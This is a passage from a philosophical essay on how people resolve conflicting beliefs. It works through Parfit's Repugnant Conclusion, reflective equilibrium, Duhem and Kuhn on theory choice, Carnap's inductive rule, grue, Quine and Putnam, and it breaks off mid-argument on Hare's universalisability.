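If Ruth finds no relevant difference between your case and Leila's, she holds three beliefs that cannot all be true: that Leila was right to break her promise, that you would be wrong to break yours, and that the two cases do not differ in any important way. Any two of these beliefs form a valid argument against the third, so a logician can prove to her that at least one is false, but not which one. Scientists are in a similar position when a prediction fails. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that the failure does not show which of the assumptions behind the prediction is false.

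Ruth might not mind much which belief she drops, but the choice is harder when every belief in the set seems obvious. The philosopher Derek Parfit found a set like this in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

### The mere addition argument

In an imaginary population, A, 10 billion people all have very good lives. Each person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes, is 100 on a scale where zero marks a life that is no better for the person than nothing. A second population, A+, adds another 10 billion people at 40. Their lives are well worth living, and they live so far away that they neither help nor harm the first group. A third population, B, has the same 20 billion people as A+, but all at 75, so the better-off have lost 25 and the worse-off have gained 35.

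The average in A+ is 70, so levelling everyone at 75, which gives B, raises the average and the total and removes the inequality. If that is an improvement, we can do the same to B by adding 20 billion people at 30 and levelling everyone at 56.25. Each round doubles the number of people and multiplies their welfare by three quarters. After sixteen rounds there are about 655 trillion people (10 billion × 2¹⁶) at a welfare of about 1 (100 × 0.75¹⁶).

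| Population | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| A+ | 20 billion | 100 for half, 40 for the rest | 1.4 trillion |
| B | 20 billion | 75 | 1.5 trillion |
| After 8 rounds | 2.56 trillion | 10 | 25.6 trillion |
| Z, after 16 rounds | 655 trillion | 1 | 657 trillion |

Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He called this larger population Z, and imagined that nothing bad happens to the people in it but that the only good things in their lives are muzak and potatoes.

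Many people who follow the argument find that they hold four beliefs.

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, and who affect nobody else, does not make an outcome worse.
2. If two populations are the same size, and one has both higher average welfare and more equality, that one is better.
3. "Better than" is transitive: if X is better than Y, and Y is better than W, then X is better than W.
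4. Z is worse than A.

Rocché gives a similar list in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, citing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng for the second belief and the philosopher Larry Temkin for the third.

These beliefs conflict less directly than they seem to. If A were better than B, then, since B is better than A+, A would also be better than A+, which the first belief rules out. So B is not worse than A, and by the same reasoning no population in the series is worse than the one before it. To conclude that Z is not worse than A, we must also assume that "not worse than" is transitive. Parfit denied that it is in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than being a doctor, which might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being a fairly successful writer is worse than being a slightly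 more successful one. Parfit thought that things as different as these two careers are only imprecisely comparable, and not because we know too little about them.

A defender of the argument can replace the long chain with a single leap from A to Z, by adding about 655 trillion people at 0.9 to A and then moving everybody to 1. The average before levelling is just over 0.9, so the levelling again raises the total, the average and equality. The four beliefs now contradict one another without any further assumption. But this levelling is harsher, because ten billion people fall from 100 to 1 so that each of the others can gain a tenth of a point. Someone who accepted the step from A+ to B may well reject this one. She can resist the long chain by saying that some outcomes are only imprecisely comparable, and the single leap by restricting the second belief.

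### Who gives up which belief

Average utilitarians rank populations by average welfare. They reject the first belief because adding people at 40 lowers the average from 100 to 70. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that this blocks the argument at its first step but also has counterintuitive results. Ranking by average welfare makes a world with one person at 101 better than a world with 10 billion people at 100.

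The average view does not even avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in every case. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, with wretched lives that average −20, and that we can add either 10 billion people at 100 or 10 trillion people at 1. The first choice brings the average across all of history to about −9 and the second to about 0.8, so an average utilitarian must prefer the 10 trillion barely good lives. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant Conclusions*, argue from cases of this kind that no approach avoids every instance of the conclusion, so avoiding it cannot help anyone choose between theories. That inference seems hasty, because a theory that prefers the barely good lives whatever happened in the past is still easier to reject than one that prefers them only after a catastrophic history.

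Critical-level theorists also reject the first belief. They hold that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero, say 50. On the stricter form of the view, a life below that level makes the world worse, so each newcomer at 40 counts as −10, and A+ is worse than A. But 10 billion newcomers at 40 then count as −100 billion, while a billion people in torment at −40 count as only −90 billion. Adding the tormented people would therefore be less bad, which Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair to people who would regret both additions, but he could not see how the view could be true.

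Someone who keeps the first belief can limit the second. On what Parfit calls Diminishing Value Views, each extra person at a given level of welfare adds less value than the last, and the total never passes a ceiling, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never passes one. At some point in the series, levelling people down therefore makes things worse. Parfit objected that the badness of misery does not diminish in this way, since the millionth person in agony matters as much as the first.

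Parfit proposed that every life worth living adds value, and that this value does not diminish as more lives are added, yet no number of drab lives is as good as many excellent ones. Critics answer that if each drab life adds the same positive amount, the sum must eventually pass any fixed amount. Parfit agreed that this follows for anything we can measure with numbers, but denied that we can measure the value of very different lives this way. We can say that Bach was a greater genius than a bad scientist, and Einstein a greater genius than a bad composer, but it would be absurd to say that Bach and Einstein were precisely equal. But his view needs more than imprecision. Even if nobody can say how many drab lives match one excellent life, some number still might.

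Temkin used the argument in the 1980s to question transitivity. He suggested that what matters in comparing two populations can depend on which two we compare. For example, inequality counts against A+ compared with B, but perhaps not compared with A, because there it arises only from adding extra people with good lives. The drawback is that B may then be better than A+, A+ as good as A, and A better than B, so someone choosing among all three could not pick the best.

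The philosophers Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer keep the first three beliefs and accept that Z is better than A. Changing the beliefs slightly does not remove the conflict. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) describe a series of proofs, several by Arrhenius, that every possible approach to population ethics has at least one consequence that seems wrong. They conclude that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, but the proofs do not show which.

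### The joint statement of 2021

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, tried to change how much weight philosophers give the fourth belief. The 29 signatories, who include Ng, Tännsjö and the economist-philosopher John Broome, agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate. They saw no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense just because many plausible principles imply the conclusion. They also agreed that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion, and took no position on whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

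They reached this agreement for different reasons, some of which others in the group reject. Some distrust the feeling of repugnance because we grasp very large numbers poorly, add up tiny amounts badly, and may picture ourselves among the people in question, which gives us a selfish reason to prefer population A. We may also mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others think the impossibility proofs are good arguments for the conclusion. Still others doubt that the conclusion is well defined, because they doubt that we can say which lives are worth living before we have settled how to rank populations.

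Parfit had already answered the point about large numbers. He wrote that even if we cannot imagine billions of drab lives, we understand the belief that no number of them would be better than A. He also conceded that many people underestimate what natural selection can do in millions of years. But a person who says that no amount of time could produce an eye by natural selection understands her claim too, and she may still believe it because she has a poor grasp of large numbers. So Parfit's answer does not rule out that people hold the belief about drab lives for the same reason. Zuber and colleagues report that late in his career he called part of his earlier reasoning a mistake, because the implausibility of a conclusion is not enough to justify rejecting strong arguments for it.

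Dean Spears, one of the signatories of *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion Is Not Necessary for Population Ethics* (2021), announced the statement online, where readers objected less to its content than to its form. One agreed with every claim in it but thought philosophers should refute views rather than sign against them in large numbers. Another saw it as an appeal to authority. A critic also asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people would not sign the opposite statement, since nobody had surveyed the field. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements about method are common in other disciplines. Another commenter defended it because the subject had developed around Parfit's search for a theory that avoids the conclusion, and because the name "Repugnant Conclusion" prejudges the matter.

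The signatures show that informed people can doubt the fourth belief, or doubt that it means anything, so nobody can treat it as beyond question. They do not show how much to doubt it, because a signatory who thinks Z better than A and one who thinks the comparison meaningless agree only that the belief should not settle the matter on its own.

### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers try to resolve such conflicts by a procedure the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described for logic in the 1950s. We reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, and we change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept. Goodman thought that rules and inferences are justified when we have brought them into agreement. The political philosopher John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the state of agreement reflective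 equilibrium.

The procedure starts from considered judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls meant verdicts that a person reaches when she is well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose. He also excluded verdicts that she holds with little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that a hesitant verdict may deserve to be given up in the end but need not be excluded at the start. Considered judgements can be about single cases, like the fourth belief, or general, like transitivity. If Tännsjö is right that people imagine themselves living in A, their verdict on Z does not meet the condition that they not stand to gain or lose.

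The next step is to look for principles that fit the judgements. The total view, which ranks populations by the sum of welfare, fits the first three beliefs about A, B and Z but not the fourth. The average view fits the last three but not the first. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person picks the principle that fits best and revises the few judgements that conflict with it. Rawls preferred *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychological work on how people deal with large numbers. She may change any of her judgements as a result.

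Norman Daniels, who developed the method, added that outside theories must rest on something other than the judgements they support. Suppose a defender of the total view claims that people cannot judge large numbers. This claim strengthens her case if she learned it from experiments on lotteries or charitable giving, but not if her only reason for believing it is that most people dislike Z.

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium aims at a set of principles and verdicts that agree with one another and with the rest of what a person believes. He doubted that anyone could complete the process, and he did not assume that it would lead everyone, or even one person on two occasions, to the same place. Even the firmest convictions, which he called "provisional fixed points", can be revised. The method requires a person to restore agreement but has no rule about which belief to give up. For example,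 the total view in population ethics implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives. Someone who holds the total view but finds this conclusion implausible can restore agreement by accepting the conclusion or by rejecting the total view.

### Coherent prejudice and unreliable verdicts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the beliefs people feel surest of at the outset are the most credible. Someone brought up in a caste system might have firm verdicts about who may eat with whom, and principles of purity that fit them exactly. If the verdicts are prejudices, fitting the principles does not justify them. T. M. Scanlon replied that the justification comes from the process, in which a person examines her verdicts and may revise them, not from her having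 started with them. This reply works best for wide equilibrium, since a believer in caste who seriously studied the arguments against it would have many opportunities to change his mind, though he might not take them.

Baumberger and Brun, who have refined the method of reflective equilibrium, concede that coherence is not sufficient and require that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility of their own. This meets Brandt's objection in principle but leaves open where the credibility comes from. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that any justification of moral principles must appeal to human judgement of some kind, because nobody can derive them from morally neutral facts. This does not show that such judgements are reliable.

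Peter Singer (2005) gave a reason to distrust many moral intuitions. Most people would switch a runaway trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans had shown more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer's explanation was that humans evolved to recoil from killing at close quarters, whereas trolleys are too recent to have shaped our feelings. He saw no moral importance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so he thought such verdicts should not guide moral theory.

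Folke Tersman replied that someone seeking wide equilibrium can take Singer's theory into account and discard the verdicts it discredits. Singer had already called the method close to vacuous, a common complaint because the method can absorb any criticism of its starting points. Scanlon, writing two years before Singer, had accepted much of this charge, but pointed out that the method still forbids us to accept or exclude any class of judgements in advance. Singer in effect wants to exclude one class, yet his argument relies on another judgement, that it doesn't matter when a way of killing became possible. That judgement is very plausible, and more general than a verdict on the footbridge case, but he offers no proof of it.

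Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) described a harder case, in which a confident, calm and well-informed man counts among his considered judgements the claim that we are morally required to kill people at random. He may follow the procedure without error, adjusting everything else to fit this claim, and his conclusion will still be unreasonable. One reply compares him to a scientist so committed to creationism that careful laboratory work cannot save his results. Another holds that someone who starts so far from the rest of us may not be unreasonable in ending there. Scanlon had already argued that we can grant that someone has searched conscientiously without granting that his conclusions are justified. We can still ask whether he chose his starting points and made his adjustments well. That seems right, but it means that following the procedure is not what makes a view reasonable. The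 man's critics must use their own judgement to assess each of his choices.

If verdicts and principles can both be unreliable, one option is always to favour one over the other. In *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, Makin (2012) argues that we are right to reject any summarising principle that conflicts with a strongly held verdict. He thinks philosophers are wrong to treat verdicts as data for a theory to explain. If you doubt that there is a raccoon in the house, you ask how I know, and I point to the paw-prints as evidence. But if you doubt that it would be wrong to tell Jones a story, you ask why, and I answer that it would hurt her feelings, which is what makes it wrong. Makin's advice would protect many verdicts against clever theories, but it cannot settle the dispute about Z, because we also hold strong verdicts that A+ is no worse than A and that B is better than A+.

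### Judgement, confidence or decision

It may seem that a person should drop the belief she is least sure of. Suppose she holds four beliefs that she treats as independent, and is 95 per cent sure of each of the first three and 80 per cent sure of the fourth. If she learns that they cannot all be true and revises her probabilities by the standard rule, she becomes about 64 per cent sure that the fourth is false and about 16 per cent sure that each of the others is. In this case comparing her confidence in each belief gives an answer, and no further choice seems necessary.

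The answer depends on the figures she started with, and so on the judgement that went into them. They reflect how sure she felt, but Brandt asked whether she ought to have felt so sure. If she learns that people misjudge large numbers, she has a reason to lower her confidence about Z, but no formula determines by how much. She should also ask whether the beliefs are independent, since the same partiality for excellent lives may explain both her dislike of Z and her reluctance to level people down to reach it.

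She can't resolve the conflict just by deciding, though some may think so. A commission that advises a government on population policy may have to adopt some principle by a vote, as a court has to rule on Mr A's cheques. But Parfit could not have come to believe that Z is better than A by resolving to, and a person can choose badly by standards she accepts herself. If she gives up transitivity to save her verdict on Z but still relies on it whenever she compares jobs or medicines, she owes an explanation of why it fails only here. Temkin tried to give one, and someone who offers none has only avoided the conflict.

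Some historical choices were more plainly mistaken than either side's choice in the dispute about Z. In the eighteenth century many Europeans believed that all human beings have a right to liberty, that Africans are human beings, and that it is permissible to enslave Africans. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu mocked the defenders of slavery by having them argue that Africans cannot be human, because if they were, people might suspect that their owners were not Christians. Denying that Africans are human removes the inconsistency as completely as rejecting slavery does. But almost everyone now agrees that the belief in Africans' humanity was the wrong one to give up, because those who gave it up had every ordinary reason to hold it and a motive for denying it.

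## Judgement in science and probability

A physicist whose prediction fails has to decide which of her assumptions to give up, much like someone whose beliefs about populations conflict. If logic does not determine physicists' choices, and we still trust their results, then we cannot dismiss a conclusion just because it depends on judgement.

### Duhem's good sense

Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, describes an experiment that many physicists thought decisive. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in a ray of polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from a glass plate should interfere with the incoming beam to produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light at a point depends on the average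 kinetic energy of the vibration there. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim fits the result if intensity depends on potential energy instead.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out from the symptoms of the whole body which organ is at fault, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. One physicist may keep the basic assumptions and add corrections, while another replaces a basic assumption, and neither can accuse the other of being illogical.

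Duhem thought some of these choices more reasonable than others. He used "good sense" to mean the motives that guide them but are not rules of logic. These motives are vague and don't strike everyone at the same time, so supporters of an old theory and a new one may quarrel for years, each side sure that good sense is with them. Jean-Baptiste Biot long defended Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, adding one correction after another. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, Biot stopped defending the theory. He could have continued by changing an assumption about how water acts on the projectiles, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

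Duhem thought physicists could improve their good sense, mainly by guarding against the vanity that makes people indulgent to their own theories and severe towards other people's. Biot had Foucault's result and Fresnel's experiments in front of him when he gave up Newton's particle theory of light, so we have grounds for crediting him with good sense besides the fact that his opponents won. He was right that Newton's version was no longer worth repairing, but that did not settle whether light contains particles. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared to, and in 1905 Einstein proposed that light does come in discrete quanta.

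### Kuhn's five values

Duhem says little about what the reasons of good sense are. The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five features of a good theory in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, but did not claim that the list was complete.

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with the results of experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it agrees with itself and with other accepted theories.
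- Scope: it explains much more than the observations that prompted it.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new findings.

Scientists who share these criteria can still apply one of them differently, or find that two of them conflict. Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the sun there. Accuracy did not settle it, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the accepted explanations of how stones fall and how water pumps work required a stationary earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in explaining general features of the planets' motion, such as their apparent reversals, because he needed one circle per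 planet and Ptolemy needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work with either system.

Even accuracy can support either of two rival theories. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction. Its rival, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist who thought it more important to explain the resemblance than the weights did not violate any of the five criteria.

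Some philosophers accused Kuhn of making science a matter of mob psychology. He answered that the five criteria are good reasons and work as values, which influence a choice without dictating it. They are considerations in the same sense as the promise and the pain. Kuhn also thought it useful for scientists to differ, because this spreads the risk of choosing between theories. If they all abandoned a theory at the first sign of trouble, nobody would develop it further, and if they all clung to it, nobody would develop a rival.

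Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Kuhn's position is less stable than this. Suppose we rank three theories by accuracy as A, B, C, by scope as B, C, A, and by simplicity as C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting values does not give us a best theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved, for voting, that no rule meeting a few reasonable conditions can turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* argues that there is no threat if we take seriously the subjective elements that Kuhn himself described. We might also ask how much more accurate one theory is than another, instead of only ranking them. But then we must decide how much accuracy is worth how much simplicity, and the two have no common unit.

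The word "values" may make scientists sound freer than they are. John Norton objects in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that people choose their values as they please and can legitimately disagree about them, whereas scientists do not treat accuracy this way. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, treats the norms of scientific method as reliable means of reaching the truth, which would explain why nobody may choose them at will. But Sankey grants that scientists still need judgement to decide which norms are relevant and how much weight to give each one.

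### The next ball from the urn

A physicist who attached a probability to each of her hypotheses could calculate which of them was probably at fault when a prediction failed. Her answer would depend on the probabilities she began with, as with the four beliefs about populations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent much of his last thirty years trying to work out a logic of such reasoning.

Suppose you draw a ball from an urn, note its colour, put it back and draw again. You know that every ball is red or blue. You have made ten draws, and eight of them were red. Carnap's rule for the probability that the next draw will be of a given colour *i* is

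(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

where n is the number of draws so far, n_i the number that produced colour *i*, k the number of colours, and λ any number from zero upwards. Using the rule is like pretending that you had already made λ draws before you began, divided equally among the colours. The higher your λ, the more slowly you learn from the real draws. For red, after eight reds in ten draws, λ = 2 gives (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75.

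| Value of λ | After 8 reds in 10 draws | After 80 in 100 | After 800 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains that Carnap objected to λ = 0 because it makes a person certain of the next result whenever all the results so far have been alike. After a single red ball, she would be sure that the next was red. Choosing between λ = 2 and λ = 10 is harder, because the ten draws do not determine which to prefer. You could treat λ itself as unknown and use the draws to make some values more probable than others, but you would then need starting probabilities for the values of λ.

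The axioms of probability do not fix λ either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states them, they require that no probability is negative, that what is certain has probability 1, and that the probability of getting either of two incompatible outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who breaks these rules will accept bets that lose her money whatever happens. For example, she might think 20p a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if a die shows a six, 20p for the same bet on a three, and 30p for a bet on either. A bookmaker can sell her the two single bets and buy the combined one from her, and she is 10p worse off however the die falls. But you can use λ = 2 and a friend λ = 10 without either of you accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Some Bayesians defend the axioms by reflective equilibrium, because they account for many good practices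 with few rules.

Impartiality may not be enough to fix λ. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the idea that alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to favour any of them. But we can count the alternatives in more than one way. For example, three draws can produce eight sequences of colours, or four totals of red.

| Reds in three draws | Number of sequences | Probability of each sequence, if all sequences are equally probable | Probability of each sequence, if all totals are equally probable |
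|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two balls are red. If all sequences are equally probable, so are red-red-red and red-red-blue, and the chance of a third red is one half. It would still be one half after a million reds, so a person who counts this way never learns from experience. Carnap's rule approaches this result as λ grows without limit. If all totals are equally probable, red-red-red is three times as probable as red-red-blue, and the chance of a third red is 0.75, which Carnap's rule gives when λ = 2. In 1950 Carnap preferred the second method because it lets people learn. That is a good reason, but it comes from a view about what reasoning is for, and many other values of λ also let people learn.

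Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, disagree about how far reason determines those beliefs. In *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, Huttegger (2016) places Laplace, Keynes and the early Carnap in an objective tradition, which holds that every rational person must adopt certain symmetry assumptions in the right conditions. For example, someone with no evidence that the order of a series of draws matters must assume that it does not. Keynes thought that people could see by "logical intuition" how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Frank Ramsey, who helped found the subjective tradition, replied of these logical relations, "I do not perceive them."

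Bruno de Finetti, the other founder, regarded even the assumption about order as a personal judgement, based on knowledge of the situation rather than ignorance of it. Someone who accepts that assumption and the others behind the rule but refuses to predict by the rule is inconsistent. But it is not irrational merely to start from different assumptions. Wilde and Williamson (2015), in *Bayesianism and Information*, distinguish an intermediate, "empirically based" subjective Bayesianism, which usually also requires people to match their beliefs to any physical chances they know. If you know that 70 per cent of the balls are red, you should expect red with probability 0.7, but you would then have no use for λ.

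The form of Carnap's rule is also open to question, because it makes the probability of red depend only on the number of reds and the number of draws. Huttegger cites Brian Skyrms's example of a wheel of fortune, where a stop at one number might reasonably make you expect stops at the numbers beside it, an expectation that Carnap's rule does not allow.

Carnap came to treat the value of λ as a choice. In a 1952 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wrote that a person who finds a preferable inductive method may switch to it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". He later retreated to the view that a more principled choice, based on a theoretical framework, is better. He had also pointed out that, for any two methods, each does better than the other in some possible circumstances. If half the balls are red, an estimate of 0.65 is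 nearer the truth than one of 0.75, but if 90 per cent are red, 0.75 is nearer. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that if we use experience to choose between values of λ, we must justify the standard by which we do so.

### Green and grue

Anyone using Carnap's rule must also choose which categories to count. In 1955 Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on this choice by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined and found green is also grue.

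Suppose you have examined 98 emeralds, all green, and set λ at 2. If you sort emeralds into green and not green, the probability that the next one is green is 99/100. If you sort them into grue and not grue, the probability that it is grue is also 99/100. If you first examine the next emerald after the date, "grue" means that it is blue. The probabilities of green and blue then add up to 1.98, so accepting both violates the axioms, but the axioms do not determine which one you should reject.

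Goodman argued that "grue" isn't artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the words one starts with. "Bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen", so they could call "green" artificial for the same reason. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions. But a community that had always used "grue" would have a record of predictions too. Carnap distinguished purely descriptive words from words that also refer to a position in space or time, and treated the choice between them as a question about which language to adopt.

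Nobody really doubts that the next emerald will be green. Someone who predicted a blue one would be like Wittgenstein's pupil, who is told to keep adding 2 and thinks that 1004 naturally follows 1000. Both examples show people relying on a shared sense of what counts as similar, which comes from neither logic nor the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* holds that the general question of how to tell good inductions from bad ones has no substantive answer, though particular versions of it do.

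### Quine and the line between logic and fact

Duhem took logic for granted and asked which physical hypothesis to revise. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the choice to all our beliefs. He denied a sharp line between statements that are true by meaning, such as "No bachelor is married", and statements that are true because of how the world is. People explain truth by meaning in terms of sameness of meaning, and sameness of meaning in terms of definition or necessity, but Quine argued that each explanation assumes an understanding of the others. In his view, we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the rest, and any of them may be revised. This includes the laws of logic, since some people had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every statement is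 either true or false.

Quine's argument implies that all inquiry involves the kind of choice Duhem described. This might support the case for judgement, but it also calls into question the definition of judgement as the ability to reach conclusions that the facts and the rules of logic do not settle. If we may revise the rules in the light of the facts, we cannot draw a permanent line between the two. Hume's two kinds of inquiry and Berlin's two baskets have the same difficulty.

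The claim still holds relative to the logic and facts that Ruth and Adam share. They accept the same inferences and the same reports about the wrist, the promise and the interview, and these leave the verdict open. This does not require a permanent boundary between logic and fact, and neither of them is proposing a new logic to settle the verdict. In 1970 Quine himself conceded that a person who appears to deny an elementary law of logic may only have changed the meaning of a word such as "not", which restores some of the contrast between logic and fact.

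### Putnam and the line between fact and value

Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), argued that science presupposes values. Physicists prefer theories that are coherent, simple and plausible, and to call a theory plausible is to evaluate it. In 1922 Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravitation that agreed with Einstein's about everything astronomers could then check. Physicists rejected it about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between the two. Putnam also argued that the past success of values such as simplicity in leading us to true theories cannot independently justify our trust in them, because we use those same values to decide which past theories were true.

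Putnam also drew attention to words that describe and evaluate at once. A historian who calls an emperor cruel describes the emperor's actions and also condemns him. Putnam doubted that anyone who did not understand why people condemn cruelty could extract a purely descriptive meaning of "cruel" and apply it to new cases as we do.

The list of scientific values may not be neutral either. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino examines the practice of appealing to values such as simplicity when the data do not single out a theory. She compares Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist work on science, which includes novelty in place of consistency. She argues that in a field whose accepted theories contain prejudices about women, requiring consistency with those theories protects the prejudices. A value that looks purely scientific may therefore have political effects.

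If Putnam is right, the gap claim cannot start from facts that are free of all evaluation. Yet a person who judges Einstein's theory simpler than Whitehead's takes no position on promises and pain. Putnam accepted that ethical judgements differ from others, but he objected to classing every statement as either fact or value and treating values as beyond reason. A doctor relies on scientific values when she concludes from an X-ray that the wrist is broken. Ruth and Adam both accept that fact, but it does not settle what you ought to do.

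### Whether the comparison helps ethics

Many defenders of moral judgement argue that science needs judgement and its conclusions are justified, so needing judgement does not stop a conclusion from being justified. The argument is sound, and it is a good reply to anyone who dismisses Ruth's verdict merely because she cannot derive it. But it does not show that moral judgement in particular yields justified verdicts. Astrologers also need judgement to weigh one planet's position against another's, and the success of physics does not justify their forecasts.

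Science differs from astrology because later observation can show that a scientist chose badly, and scientists take notice when it does. Your estimate and that of your friend with λ = 10 differ by 0.10 after ten draws. After a thousand draws, 800 of them red, they differ by about 0.002, although neither of you has persuaded the other. Kepler's improved version of Copernicus's system made much better predictions than Ptolemy's system. In 1971 Clifford Will calculated that if Whitehead's theory of gravity were true, gravity would vary in a way that instruments on the earth would already have detected.

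In an essay of the late 1970s, Quine wrote of the methodological infirmity of ethics compared with science, because people can test a scientific theory against events they predict and observe but have no similar test for a moral code. Harman's argument that moral claims do not explain our observations supports a similar conclusion.

The contrast between science and ethics is not absolute. Foucault's result corrected Biot only because Biot had the good sense to accept it. Duhem mentions the chemical law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. No measurement could refute this law by itself, because some whole numbers will always fit the measurement to within its margin of error. Chemists would abandon the law only if the whole theory around it failed. Someone who starts with λ = 1,000 is still far from everyone else after a thousand draws. A green emerald in 2100 will refute the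 prediction that emeralds are grue, but not the same prediction with a date a century later.

Moral experience can also change people's minds. Suppose Ruth takes the friend to the interview and comes home to find the neighbour grey with pain, and it strikes her that she was wrong. If she had underestimated how bad the pain would be, she has learned a fact, and Adam can fairly say that she should have listened to him. But if the pain is exactly what she expected, Adam will say that she now sees how much it matters, and someone who shares her old view will say that a distressing sight has upset her judgement. Ruth can see the colour of the next ball without knowing the right value of λ, but she cannot tell whether Adam or his opponent is right without already knowing how much three hours of pain weighs against a promise.

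## The objection that judgement reduces to logic

Ruth cannot learn by observation how much three hours of pain weighs against a promise. She might be able to work it out by logic, if logic can do more than draw conclusions from a list of facts. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the word "ought" has a logic of its own, which limits what anybody can consistently say with it. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all must accept a certain moral principle or contradict herself. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that people who judge well are following a pattern, whether or not they can state it. If one of these arguments succeeds, judgement may be only a matter of being consistent, or of following a rule that nobody has written down yet.

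### Hare and the chain of debtors

Hare held that moral statements have two logical features. They are prescriptive, so a person who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something accepts an instruction to do it. They are also universal, so a verdict on one person commits the speaker to the same verdict on anybody in exactly the same situation. If I say that you would be wrong to break a promise to me, I must also say that I would be wrong to break the same promise to you if we changed places. The introductory article *Richard M. Hare* points out that Kant's categorical imperative contains the same idea of universality.

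In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare adapted a parable from the Gospel of Matthew. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to have debtors locked up until they pay. B wonders whether he ought to do this to A.

1. B says, "I ought to have A locked up, because he won't pay me."
2. Moral statements are universal, and B won't pay C, so B must agree that C ought to have him locked up.
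3. Moral statements are prescriptive, so in agreeing to this B accepts the instruction "Let C have me locked up."
4. B does not accept that instruction.
5. So B cannot consistently say that he ought to have A locked up.

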